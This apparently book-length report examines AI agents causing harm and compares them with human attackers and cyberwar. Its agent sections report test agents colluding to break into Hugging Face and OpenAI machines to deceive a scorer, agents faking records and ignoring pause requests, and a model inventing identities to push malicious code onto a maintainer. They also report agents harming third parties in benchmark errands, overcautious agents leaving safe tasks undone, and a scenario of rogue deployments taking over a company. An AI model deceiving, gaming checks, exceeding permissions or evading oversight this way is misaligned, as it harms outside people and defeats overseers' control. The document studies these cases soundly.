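The AI agent Luna has cost the backers of Andon Market about $40,000 and ordered too many candles. Other agents have stolen data, broken into a company's servers and tried to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code. Sometimes the operator wanted this, and sometimes the agent acted against the operator's wishes. An agent can also hurt someone unintentionally while doing an ordinary task.

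Most of these agents typed commands instead of clicking through windows, but all of them were screen-only actors.

### Criminals and spies who used AI

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped to break in, chose which files to take, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. In an ordinary gang, several people might share this work. Anthropic did not say how much the victims paid.

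Three months later Anthropic described a spying campaign that it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to AgentLair (2026), Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also hindered its operators by exaggerating its results, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work.

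AgentLair estimates the human effort for a targeted intrusion at roughly twenty minutes. That figure can hardly include the time spent building the system that ran the agents or reading what they stole. Nearly all public information about both cases comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, the model the attackers used. Anthropic has reasons to present Claude as capable and itself as vigilant, although admitting that spies use Claude may not be good for its business.

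In 2026 other companies began to describe similar attacks. *The First LLM Agent Cyberattack* (DrMBL), an account of research by the security company Sysdig, reports that on 10 May somebody broke into a server running Marimo, a free programming tool. An AI agent then took over and copied a database in under an hour. According to a reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI’s Cyberattack on Hugging Face*, CNN reported a case in Taiwan in August in which several agents worked at the same time to find and break into user accounts.

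People were behind each of these attacks, and the agents took data. The agents mainly saved labour. Without agents, a skilled intruder can copy a database in an afternoon, but can't easily attack thirty organisations while stepping in only a few times for each.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, though nobody had asked them to.

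The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with some of its usual safeguards turned down. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without Internet access. Most of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

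About 1,200 of the agents found a way to send each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

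On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the Internet and shared them with the others. Early the next morning it found a way to read files from the company's servers. By that afternoon the agents were running their own commands there, and hundreds had dropped other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The busiest phase had lasted less than a day, and nobody knows how much further the agents would have got.

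According to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered a record of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. That averages one every 22 seconds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers, gained administrator-level access to several groups of them, and obtained credentials for databases, code and Hugging Face's internal messaging.

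The agents did little with this access. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. The agents also reached credentials for four accounts on four other services, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

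Between 13 and 19 July, agents went back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a group of research machines. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI then restricted access to the research model and delayed the training of others. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May.

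### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face assumed that the agents had come to steal the answers to their test. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. After reading the paper describing ExploitGym, the agents concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they saw this as their problem.

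Many of them could not have obtained it honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. So the agents set out to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check and they could have received full marks by submitting their flags on the first night.

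Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were attacking an outside company without permission, but joined in anyway, partly to help the other agents. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It also had others recruit agents for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing, and several agreed.

These agents recruited hundreds of helpers in a few hours without paying anyone, whereas Dylan Earl's handlers spent months on Telegram before the fire in Leyton and then quarrelled over the fee. The agents had an unusual advantage, since nearly all the helpers were copies of the same model and had much the same goal. But they weren't especially well organised, and some ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work.

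The investigators describe the limits of their work at length. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they would examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigation did not cover the agents' behaviour during training or their later attack on OpenAI's own machines. The investigators took no payment, but they admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

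The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record, although all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation," according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The evidence for the scale of the attack is better than these problems suggest, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, but the accounts of motive depend more on the AI's reading.

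### A warning shot or a badly run test?

Cotra was more alarmed after the investigation than before it. Six months earlier, researchers had documented cheating in which a single agent might alter a test so that it would pass. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra said she felt the attack was more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full AI takeover.

She thinks that within another six months, advanced agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment," copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She can imagine them then weakening the company's monitoring and recruiting newer models. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI until the agents in effect controlled it. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

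Cotra's estimate covers how the agents behaved, including how many cooperated and how ambitious and deceptive they were. It doesn't measure the damage, which was small. Hiding for months would also be much harder than anything these agents managed. They caused an outage on 4 July and set off an alarm on 19 July. Cotra points out that they were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. The July attack is therefore weak evidence of how well they would have hidden if they had tried.

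Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. She argues that basic engineering would have prevented the attack, and that talk of AI acting on its own lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Cal Newport had made a similar argument in July in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, writing that a system built for hacking had hacked something and that OpenAI had been sloppy about where it let the system run. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told CNBC that in some of the cases involving other services "the front door was left open."

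Khlaaf is probably right that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, for instance by running the test on machines with no connection to anything else. Newport's account, in which one model tried to steal the answers, has held up less well because it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents that already had the answers worked together for days. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI and cybersecurity at Meta, agreed that the test was normal, but told Scientific American that the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

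Carelessness is also a poor reason to dismiss the case. Opexus carelessly left Muneeb Akhter's account open, and he deleted 96 databases. Many organisations will give agents more access than they need and watch them less closely than OpenAI did.

Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI with computer crime, and said the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A reader replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, because the case looked more like recklessness.

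### False identities in a British test

A few days after the Hugging Face attack ended, a different company's model took actions against real people and organisations during a British government test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times across seven models, with Internet access allowed and the filters that normally block cyberattacks turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

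In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them to run malicious programs. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only on an isolated system. AISI found no resulting harm.

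Whoever was behind Jia Tan probably used the same trick at XZ Utils, where accounts with almost no history pressed Lasse Collin to accept help. But Jia Tan also did more than two years of useful work, which gave Collin reason to trust him. Mythos 5 was active for at most four days and hadn't earned anyone's trust.

AISI thinks the agent deceived people to finish its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. AISI is unsure whether the agent understood that the people were real. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed. Anthropic assessed several cybersecurity incidents and could not identify a single cause, though it found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning.

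One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with any agent on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts.

AISI had no real-time monitoring of the runs. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the agents' first unsanctioned actions, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had dealt with. It now wants a specific reason before giving an agent Internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. AISI admits that in several cases only the vigilance of the people involved prevented a worse outcome.

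### Ordinary errands that hurt someone

Suppose a colleague asks an office assistant to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The booking page lists the hot tub at 40°C, and Mei's client record notes that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. The request and the two pages are harmless on their own, but a careful assistant would connect the two facts and ask before booking.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests computer-use agents in 600 situations involving medicines, allergies, consent and other everyday risks to a third person. In each, the agent reads an email, opens a website, fills in a form and confirms a booking or order, which takes at least 10 to 12 steps. A safe alternative is always available.

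Every situation comes in several versions that differ in one place. In one version, the agent can learn of the danger only by combining facts from different screens. In another, the user adds a sentence that states the danger outright. A safe version, in which the tub is at 32°C, helps identify agents that avoid harm only by doing nothing. The website's records show whether the agent confirmed the harmful choice, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

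Zhou and colleagues tested 11 models, some of them with and without written reasoning before each action. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model and setting | Did the harm when it had to combine screens | Did the harm when the user stated it | Finished the safe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6 | 10.9 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high reasoning | 47.3 | 1.6 | 95.3 |
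| Kimi-K3, maximum reasoning | 37.8 | 3.4 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high reasoning | 17.5 | 1.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning | 3.6 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high reasoning | 0.2 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.4 |

The agents had nearly always opened the page with the decisive fact, and many understood it. When Zhou and colleagues showed reasoning models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models answered "stop" in 90 to 97% of the harmful cases, yet they carried out 18 to 51% of those harms when doing the task themselves. One agent wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, and then booked the scan. With reasoning turned on, an added instruction to look for anything unsafe before acting lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rate of harmful actions from 50% to 28%.

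OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did far less harm, though some also got much less done. GPT-6.1 Sol with high reasoning ran out of steps on three-quarters of the safe tasks, so its 0.2% is almost no evidence of how cautious it is. The same model with low reasoning struck the best balance between avoiding harm and completing work.

The experiment lacks a fair human comparison. Two people reviewed a sample of the situations and would not have gone through with any of the harmful ones. But they were judging each case, which the models also do well when asked. A tired receptionist making many bookings might do worse. The websites were also artificial, and each agent tried each version only once.

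These cases involve no intruder, and the agent needs no facilitator. The user has already authorized it to book, and the pregnant woman will walk to the hot tub herself. One bad booking does far less harm than closing a car factory, but a popular agent might make millions of bookings. The same kind of mistake can hurt companies. In April 2026, an agent trying to be helpful destroyed live data at a company called PocketOS, according to AgentLair.

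### Could an agent keep a remote job?

North Korea's IT workers need false papers and people hired to pose as them to get a job, but then they must do the work or pay someone else to do it. An AI agent in their place would also have to satisfy an employer, though it might only have to do so briefly, since many of those jobs seem to have been short.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do work that people are paid to do remotely. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, published it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, architectural designs and video games. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. This result describes the agents of 2025 better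 than those of late 2026. It also shows that an agent could be useful to a spy while still far from replacing a freelancer, since Anthropic caught the Chinese group using Claude that same autumn.

### Beside the human cases

On the scores used for people, the largest known effects of AI agents look like this:

| Score | Human cases | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit | Ransom demands of over $500,000, made for a human criminal; no public figure for payments |
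| Physical consequence | Five weeks without production at Jaguar Land Rover; about 1,000 centrifuges broken at Natanz | None publicly known |
| Organisational position | Jia Tan's control over XZ Utils for more than a year | Administrator-level access at Hugging Face for about two days, and at OpenAI |

The gap in money is enormous, but the agents that got furthest weren't trying to make any. They held credentials that a thief might have sold or used for extortion, but they searched Hugging Face for clues about a test. No one is publicly known to have directed an agent at a factory's controls. The low scores for money and physical consequence reflect what agents have done, so they are weak evidence of what agents could do for someone who wanted cash or a blackout. The spying case Anthropic reported is better evidence of agents' limits, because a capable group wanted results and most of the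 intrusions failed.

Agents have come closest to matching humans in gaining organisational position. The Bangladesh Bank hackers took about a year to get from their first deceptive emails to being able to send payment orders. The agents at Hugging Face went from finding a set of exposed credentials to administrator-level access in about two days. The comparison is rough, because hundreds of copies of the agents worked around the clock and Hugging Face was a different kind of target. The agents also lost their access almost at once, whereas Jia Tan kept his for more than a year by being useful.

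OpenAI had put the agents on its own machines, so they did not have to fool a recruiter or borrow anyone's passport to get access.

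## Why have remote attacks rarely decided a war?

Governments can spend more on hacking than any thief, and in wartime they have less reason to hold back. Russia's hackers had been attacking Ukraine for eight years when Russia invaded in February 2022, but they did not paralyse the country within days, though some commentators had expected them to. Several scholars had already argued that cyberattacks were unlikely to win wars.

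### Three sceptical arguments

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that no computer attack had ever been an act of war. Following the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, he defined an act of war as one that is violent, forces an opponent to do something, and serves a political purpose. Rid found no computer attack that met all three conditions. He regards such attacks as new versions of sabotage, espionage and subversion (weakening an institution from within). John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place* that war requires force, but the force need not kill anyone.

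This is partly a dispute about the word "war". The NotPetya attack of 2017 did the same damage whether we call it war or sabotage, so Rid's definition can't show that remote attacks are harmless. *Correspondence*, an exchange between scholars, quotes Lucas Kello, who thinks Clausewitz's framework hides the danger because computer attacks widen the range of harm possible between peace and war.

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argues that computer attacks alone cannot conquer a country and can rarely coerce one. A blackout weakens the victim only until the power comes back. Unless the damage lasts, the attacker needs troops or aircraft ready to take advantage of it. Computer attacks should therefore mainly help states that are already strong, a conclusion the Belfer Center's *Making Sense of Cyberwar* repeats.

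Threats of remote attack don't work well either. A government that threatens to bomb a port can show its bombers. If it threatens to shut down the port's computers, it has to reveal enough to be believed, and the port's operators may then find the weakness and fix it. If the attacker stays hidden, the victim doesn't know whom to give in to, and Gartzke points out that demands might come from someone who had nothing to do with the attack.

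Ransomware gangs regularly coerce people, but they do the damage first and then charge to undo it. They also demand only money, and a government would be very unlikely to give up territory to recover its files.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, who also studied the bias in security firms' reports, explains why the attacks themselves tend to disappoint. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer treats hacking as a form of subversion, because it turns a system against its owner. This is cheaper than bombing, but the attacker has to find a weakness that the owner missed, learn how the system works, and stay hidden meanwhile. An owner who notices can lock the attacker out. The attacker therefore has to trade off three things:

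- Speed is how soon the operation produces an effect.
- Intensity is how badly it affects each target and how many targets it affects.
- Control is how far the attacker can make the system do what is intended, and nothing else.

An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. An attack that reaches more systems gives more victims a chance to notice it. Limiting the damage to chosen targets takes extra work and usually means doing less damage.

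In 2014 Russian hackers had only about two months to prepare an attack on the computers of Ukraine's election commission. They disabled the system a few days before the presidential vote, but they had overlooked its backups, and the commission restored it in time.

Two attacks from 2017 show the trade-off more clearly, because the same Russian military intelligence group carried out both with largely the same code:

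| | NotPetya, June 2017 | BadRabbit, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 months | 12 months |
| How it spread | By itself, after a software update | Users installed a fake update |
| Reach | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and victims in 65 countries | About 200 targets |
| Victims' data | Destroyed | Recoverable |
| Economic effect | About 0.5% of Ukraine's yearly output | Too small to measure |

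NotPetya was fast and did enormous damage, but its makers lost control of it. It hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, and the United States later imposed sanctions. The same group spent twice as long on BadRabbit, made its damage reversible, and gave up the automatic spread that had made NotPetya so destructive. Ukraine stayed on its pro-European course after both attacks.

The comparison has weak points. The figure of 500,000 computers comes from one anonymous expert, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped. About 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is odd if it was a controlled Russian attack. Maschmeyer also tested his theory on only five operations, all in one conflict.

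Jason Healey (2022) objected that these trade-offs don't by themselves show that hacking is of little use to states. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that hacking becomes less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. If so, it should be least effective in a war.

### Viasat

Russia's best-known wartime remote attack began about an hour before its troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022. Hackers got into the network that managed satellite internet service for Viasat, an American company, and sent commands that made customers' modems overwrite part of their memory. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. More than 20 governments blamed Russia, according to the Lieber Institute.

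Ukraine's army and police were Viasat customers, so the attack's military purpose was fairly obvious, but its effect is much less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications." He later said the army had used Viasat only as a backup and that its main landlines had kept working.

In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Jon Bateman (2022) doubts that the attack had no effect. Ukrainian commanders near Kyiv described losing their radio and satellite links in the first days of the war. They blamed jamming, which requires transmitters in the area, but soldiers under fire may not have known whether their modem had been jammed or hacked. Bateman considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack made the communications problems worse. Ukraine also had a reason to play down its losses, because it wanted to maintain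 morale and Western support.

Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from these facts. One called the Viasat attack perhaps the most strategically important computer attack in wartime history, and another said it gave Russia no military advantage. More than a year and a half into the war, the American research organisation CNA (2023) still found no consensus on how to assess the evidence from Ukraine.

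The attack probably took over a year to prepare, according to *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Maschmeyer, 2024). Even if it helped the assault on Kyiv, the assault failed.

### Kyivstar and the captured employee

In December 2023 the group behind NotPetya destroyed the core of the network at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. The Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Kyivstar Telecommunications Attack* says that Kyivstar had about 24 million subscribers and that the disruption lasted several days and affected air-raid alerts. The CyberWire's *Ukraine at D+666* (2023) reported that the attack was regarded as Russia's most effective since the one on Viasat. The Kyivstar attack is not known to have changed anything at the front.

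If Ukraine's account is right, the hackers did not do this entirely remotely. Illia Vitiuk, a senior official in Ukraine's security service, said they got in "through a company insider" but did not make clear whether the insider helped willingly.

An attack on Ukrtelecom, an internet provider, in March 2022 also depended on an employee. Russian hackers used the login of someone who worked in territory that the Russian army had occupied. Maschmeyer doubts that the employee gave it up voluntarily, which would make the employee, in effect, a facilitator whom soldiers had captured. The attack took only a month to prepare, yet it did severe damage and did not spread to anyone else. Maschmeyer's explanation for this apparent exception to the rule that an attacker can't have speed, intensity and control together is that the army had supplied a shortcut.

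Ukrtelecom also caused part of its outage deliberately, by cutting off most private and business customers to protect service for the army and other essential users. Jaguar Land Rover similarly shut down its own systems.

### Hackers compared with missiles

Russian forces attacked many of the same kinds of target with missiles and with software, which allows a rough comparison. In the first four months of the war they carried out 3,654 missile strikes and only about 50 destructive computer attacks, according to figures that Bateman collected. He judges that the average missile strike also did more for Russia. These are some of the outages:

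| Cause | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Viasat attack, 2022 | Satellite internet for thousands of Ukrainian customers | Over two weeks for some |
| Ukrtelecom attack, 2022 | About 85% of the company's connectivity | About a day |
| Kyivstar attack, 2023 | Mobile service for about 24 million subscribers | Several days |
| Strikes on the power system, 2022 | Electricity for hundreds of thousands to millions of people at a time | Hours to weeks |

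Some Viasat customers waited longer for service to return than many Ukrainians whose power station had been shelled, but the damage from remote attacks was easier to repair. Viasat could send people new modems, and a phone company can reinstall software from a backup. When a missile destroys a large transformer, engineers need a replacement, which manufacturers usually build to order. Russia could also fire again the next week without finding a new weakness in the target.

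The contrast between hacking and physical attack is sharpest for electricity. In April 2022 Russian hackers tried to cut power to up to two million people in Ukraine, but Ukrainian defenders and a Slovak security company stopped them. That November, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that recent Russian air strikes had left 4.5 million people without power.

Bateman, writing in December 2022, knew of no wartime blackout that hackers had caused. Mandiant later found that hackers had interfered with a Ukrainian substation that autumn, at about the time of a wave of missile strikes. Zhora told Maschmeyer that nobody could tell whether the hackers or the missiles had cut the power. If the hackers did cause an outage, it was a small part of a much larger blackout.

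Russia used its hackers mainly to spy. In those four months, Ukraine counted 242 operations that gathered information and 56 that disrupted something. The spying also seems to have brought little military benefit. Russian gunners relied mostly on drones to find their targets, and the army often fired at places of no military value, for which it hardly needed stolen information.

### When there are soldiers to follow up

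The limited effect of remote attacks in Ukraine may have more to do with Russia than with hacking itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes profound differences between the Russian and American approaches, including their aims and attitudes to collateral damage. Other countries have combined hackers with conventional forces more successfully.

Bateman gives two examples. American agencies combined hacking, intercepted signals and electronic warfare to locate and kill hundreds or thousands of people in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. In 2007 Israel disrupted Syria's air defences, partly by hacking, while its jets destroyed a secret nuclear site.

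The American raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 looks similar. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly listed Cyber Command among the commands that had supported the raid and said that Iran's missile defences did not appear to have detected the aircraft. American officials later told reporters that Cyber Command had disrupted those defences. How much this contributed can only be inferred, because the bombers were designed to avoid radar and Israel had already spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defences.

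The evidence about Caracas is also mixed. The city lost power on 3 January 2026 as American forces arrived to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Donald Trump said that American expertise had turned off most of the lights, and Caine said that Cyber Command had helped to clear a path for the helicopters. Neither explained how. Officials later told reporters that a computer attack had cut the power and that most residents had it back within minutes. But other reports described physical damage to substations, so hackers may have caused only part of the blackout.

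A few minutes of darkness would normally achieve very little, but in Caracas they may have been enough because the helicopters were already on their way. Blanking a radar screen may likewise be enough when bombers are overhead. In each of these cases the attacker already had a much stronger air force, so they support Gartzke more than they refute him, though they also show that remote attacks can matter a good deal in war.

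### Would more hackers have made the difference?

Remote attacks may have rarely decided wars because they are a weak weapon, or because no government has had enough skilled people to use them properly. A shortage of people would not limit an actor with plenty of labour, such as an AI that could run many copies of itself.

Some evidence suggests that Russia ran short of hackers and tools. Destructive attacks hit 22 Ukrainian organisations in the first week of the invasion, then about three a week for the next five weeks, and about one a week by mid-April. New kinds of data-wiping software also stopped appearing for months, as though the hackers had used up their stock. Bateman considers 25 possible reasons for Russia's poor results, and gives high importance to the small size of its hacking force and the time it took to replace used tools. He thinks the attacks could well have had strategic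 effects over time if Russia had kept up its opening pace.

Even the United States may be short of hackers for a major war. In 2022 its Cyber Command had about 6,200 people in 133 teams, only 27 of which were mainly responsible for wartime attacks. Bateman thinks a war would probably require many times more.

War on the Rocks instead blames organisation. It argues that Cyber Command inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency, so operations that could help within hours take weeks or months, even though limits in skill or technology don't require the delay.

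More labour could also ease part of Maschmeyer's trade-off, because more people can do more of the work of studying an unfamiliar control system and writing software for it. Practice helps too. The group that attacked the Ukrainian substation in 2022 prepared in about two months, compared with 31 months for its 2016 attack on Kyiv's grid. Maschmeyer replies that the later attack drew on years of earlier experience, and that the group would still face trade-offs at its new level of skill.

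Other limits would remain even with more hackers. Hackers can reach only what a computer controls, and each additional target increases the chance that someone detects them. Ukraine's internet had no single point of failure, and foreign companies helped to defend its networks and move its data abroad. Bateman doubts that even two or three times as many Russian attacks would have been enough.

Gartzke's point about temporary damage depends partly on how often attackers can strike. If they could break systems as fast as the owners repaired them, a series of short outages would become a long one. Russia did something like this to Ukraine's power stations with missiles, but no government is known to have kept it up with hackers, who would have to find new ways in as the owners closed the old ones. Even a country without phones or electricity can keep fighting, so the attacker would still need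 soldiers to occupy it.

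## Which limits hold when an agent has a computer?

The hackers who caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout had the operators' authority over the circuit breakers, but they had nobody at the substations to stop technicians from closing them again. Conversely, an agent can have everything it needs to perform an act except permission. Removing one of these limits does not remove the other.

### One click on three computers

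What an agent can do by clicking a "Confirm" button depends on which accounts are logged in on the computer. On a newly installed computer with no accounts, the click might close a settings window, and the agent can do little beyond changing files on that machine and filling in web forms anonymously. On a computer logged in to a personal bank account, the same click might send $2,000 to a landlord. On a finance manager's computer, with a list of supplier payments open for approval, it might release $400,000.

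The agent acts through the same keyboard each time and needs the same skill to use it. Adding a robot arm to the computer with no accounts would not let the agent pay the supplier, and the finance manager's login would not let it take a drug test or turn a valve that has only a handwheel.

The Akhter brothers' case is close to a natural experiment. Both were engineers with similar backgrounds, but after Opexus fired them, only Muneeb's account still worked, so only he could delete databases.

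### How much authority agents receive

*TClone* reports that a desktop agent can reach at least a hundred times more files than its tasks use. The researchers therefore recorded what people used in each application and blocked agents from the rest. This worked for most tasks in ordinary applications, but not for installing software or changing system settings, which requires less predictable access. Their system can also undo an agent's damage to files by restoring a saved copy of the desktop, but it can't recall a sent email or reverse a payment.

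The number of files is a crude measure of authority, since a single file may hold the password to a company's bank account.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 publicly available tools, which are functions an agent can call to, for example, read a calendar, send an email or click a mouse. It separates tools that only read or analyse information from "action" tools, which change something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65%, although they made up only 36% of the tools available.

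Much of what these tools change is still inside a computer. Editing a file counts as an action, and about 90% of the downloads were of software development and other IT tools. Downloads are also an imperfect guide to use, because they count installations, not what agents did afterwards. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, which are the packages in which developers publish these tools.

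General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or a whole desktop, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Their spread makes authority harder to measure, because a tool that clicks a mouse has no single obvious purpose, as a tool that transfers cryptocurrency does, and can reach whatever the user has logged in to, as on the three computers above.

Servers with payment tools grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, roughly matching the 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds. People also retain some authority. For example, the medical tools Stein found could process images but not authorise prescriptions. Neither study shows how much money agents have permission to move.

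### Stopping a payment

Once an agent can order a payment, what stands in its way is mostly up to banks and colleagues.

A bank can sometimes get the money back. The victim asks the sending bank for a recall and files a complaint with the FBI, whose recovery team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the news site Security Point Break (2026). The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a freeze rate of 61% for the 3,574 cases in which the money went to an American account. The other 326 or so, presumably transfers abroad, averaged about $1 million each, and the team froze a little over half of the money.

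These rates apply only to the cases the team took on, which were fewer than four in every thousand complaints to the FBI that year. The frozen money came to about 3% of all reported losses. A recall also fails if the money has already left the account, as most of it had in Manila.

A fixed delay can work even before anyone notices a theft. The 14-day wait for withdrawals kept the Munchables developer from quickly cashing out most of what he took. But a delay also holds up honest customers, and many cryptocurrency transfers have no delay.

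Companies often require a second person to approve a large payment or an important change. This kind of check stopped Claude Mythos 5 during the British test, when the maintainer of a software project refused its malicious code. But an approval is of little use if an intruder can supply it from the same network. The Bangladesh Bank hackers could send orders as if the bank's staff had approved them.

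Genuine approvers can also approve the wrong thing. Bybit's wallet required several people to sign each transfer. The thieves tampered with the software that showed the signers what they were approving, and the signers approved a transfer that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The same kind of failure happened without any tampering at Citibank in 2020. Three people approved what they thought was an interest payment of about $8 million to the cosmetics company Revlon's lenders, and the bank sent nearly $900 million. Some lenders kept about $500 million until an appeal court ruled for Citibank two years later.

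A second approver helps more if they don't rely on the same screen to check the payment. The FBI advises people to confirm any change of payment details with the intended recipient, using a phone number they already had, because a thief's email may include a false one.

### Checking a face or a signature

Some institutions insist on seeing a person. These checks hinder actors who have only a computer, which is why North Korean IT workers pay Americans to pass them. But the checks fail when the person who passes them is acting for someone else. A bank clerk can confirm that a student's passport is genuine and still open an account that the student will hand over to a thief.

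A notary adds a witness, who checks a signer's identity and watches the person sign, and courts and property registries rely on the notary's stamp. In 2024 an unknown company announced an auction of Graceland, Elvis Presley's former home in Memphis, to recover a $3.8 million loan it claimed to have made to his late daughter. The papers carried the signature of a Florida notary, who swore that she had never met the daughter or notarised anything for her, and a judge blocked the sale. Lisa Findley, a Missouri woman, had forged the papers and was later sentenced to four years and nine months in prison.

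The forgery got as far as a published auction date, but it named a real notary, who could deny notarizing it. A dishonest notary might not have denied it. Most American states now let notaries witness signatures by video, so the signer doesn't have to appear in person, and the Arup theft showed that a face on a video call can be faked.

### Springs and one-way links

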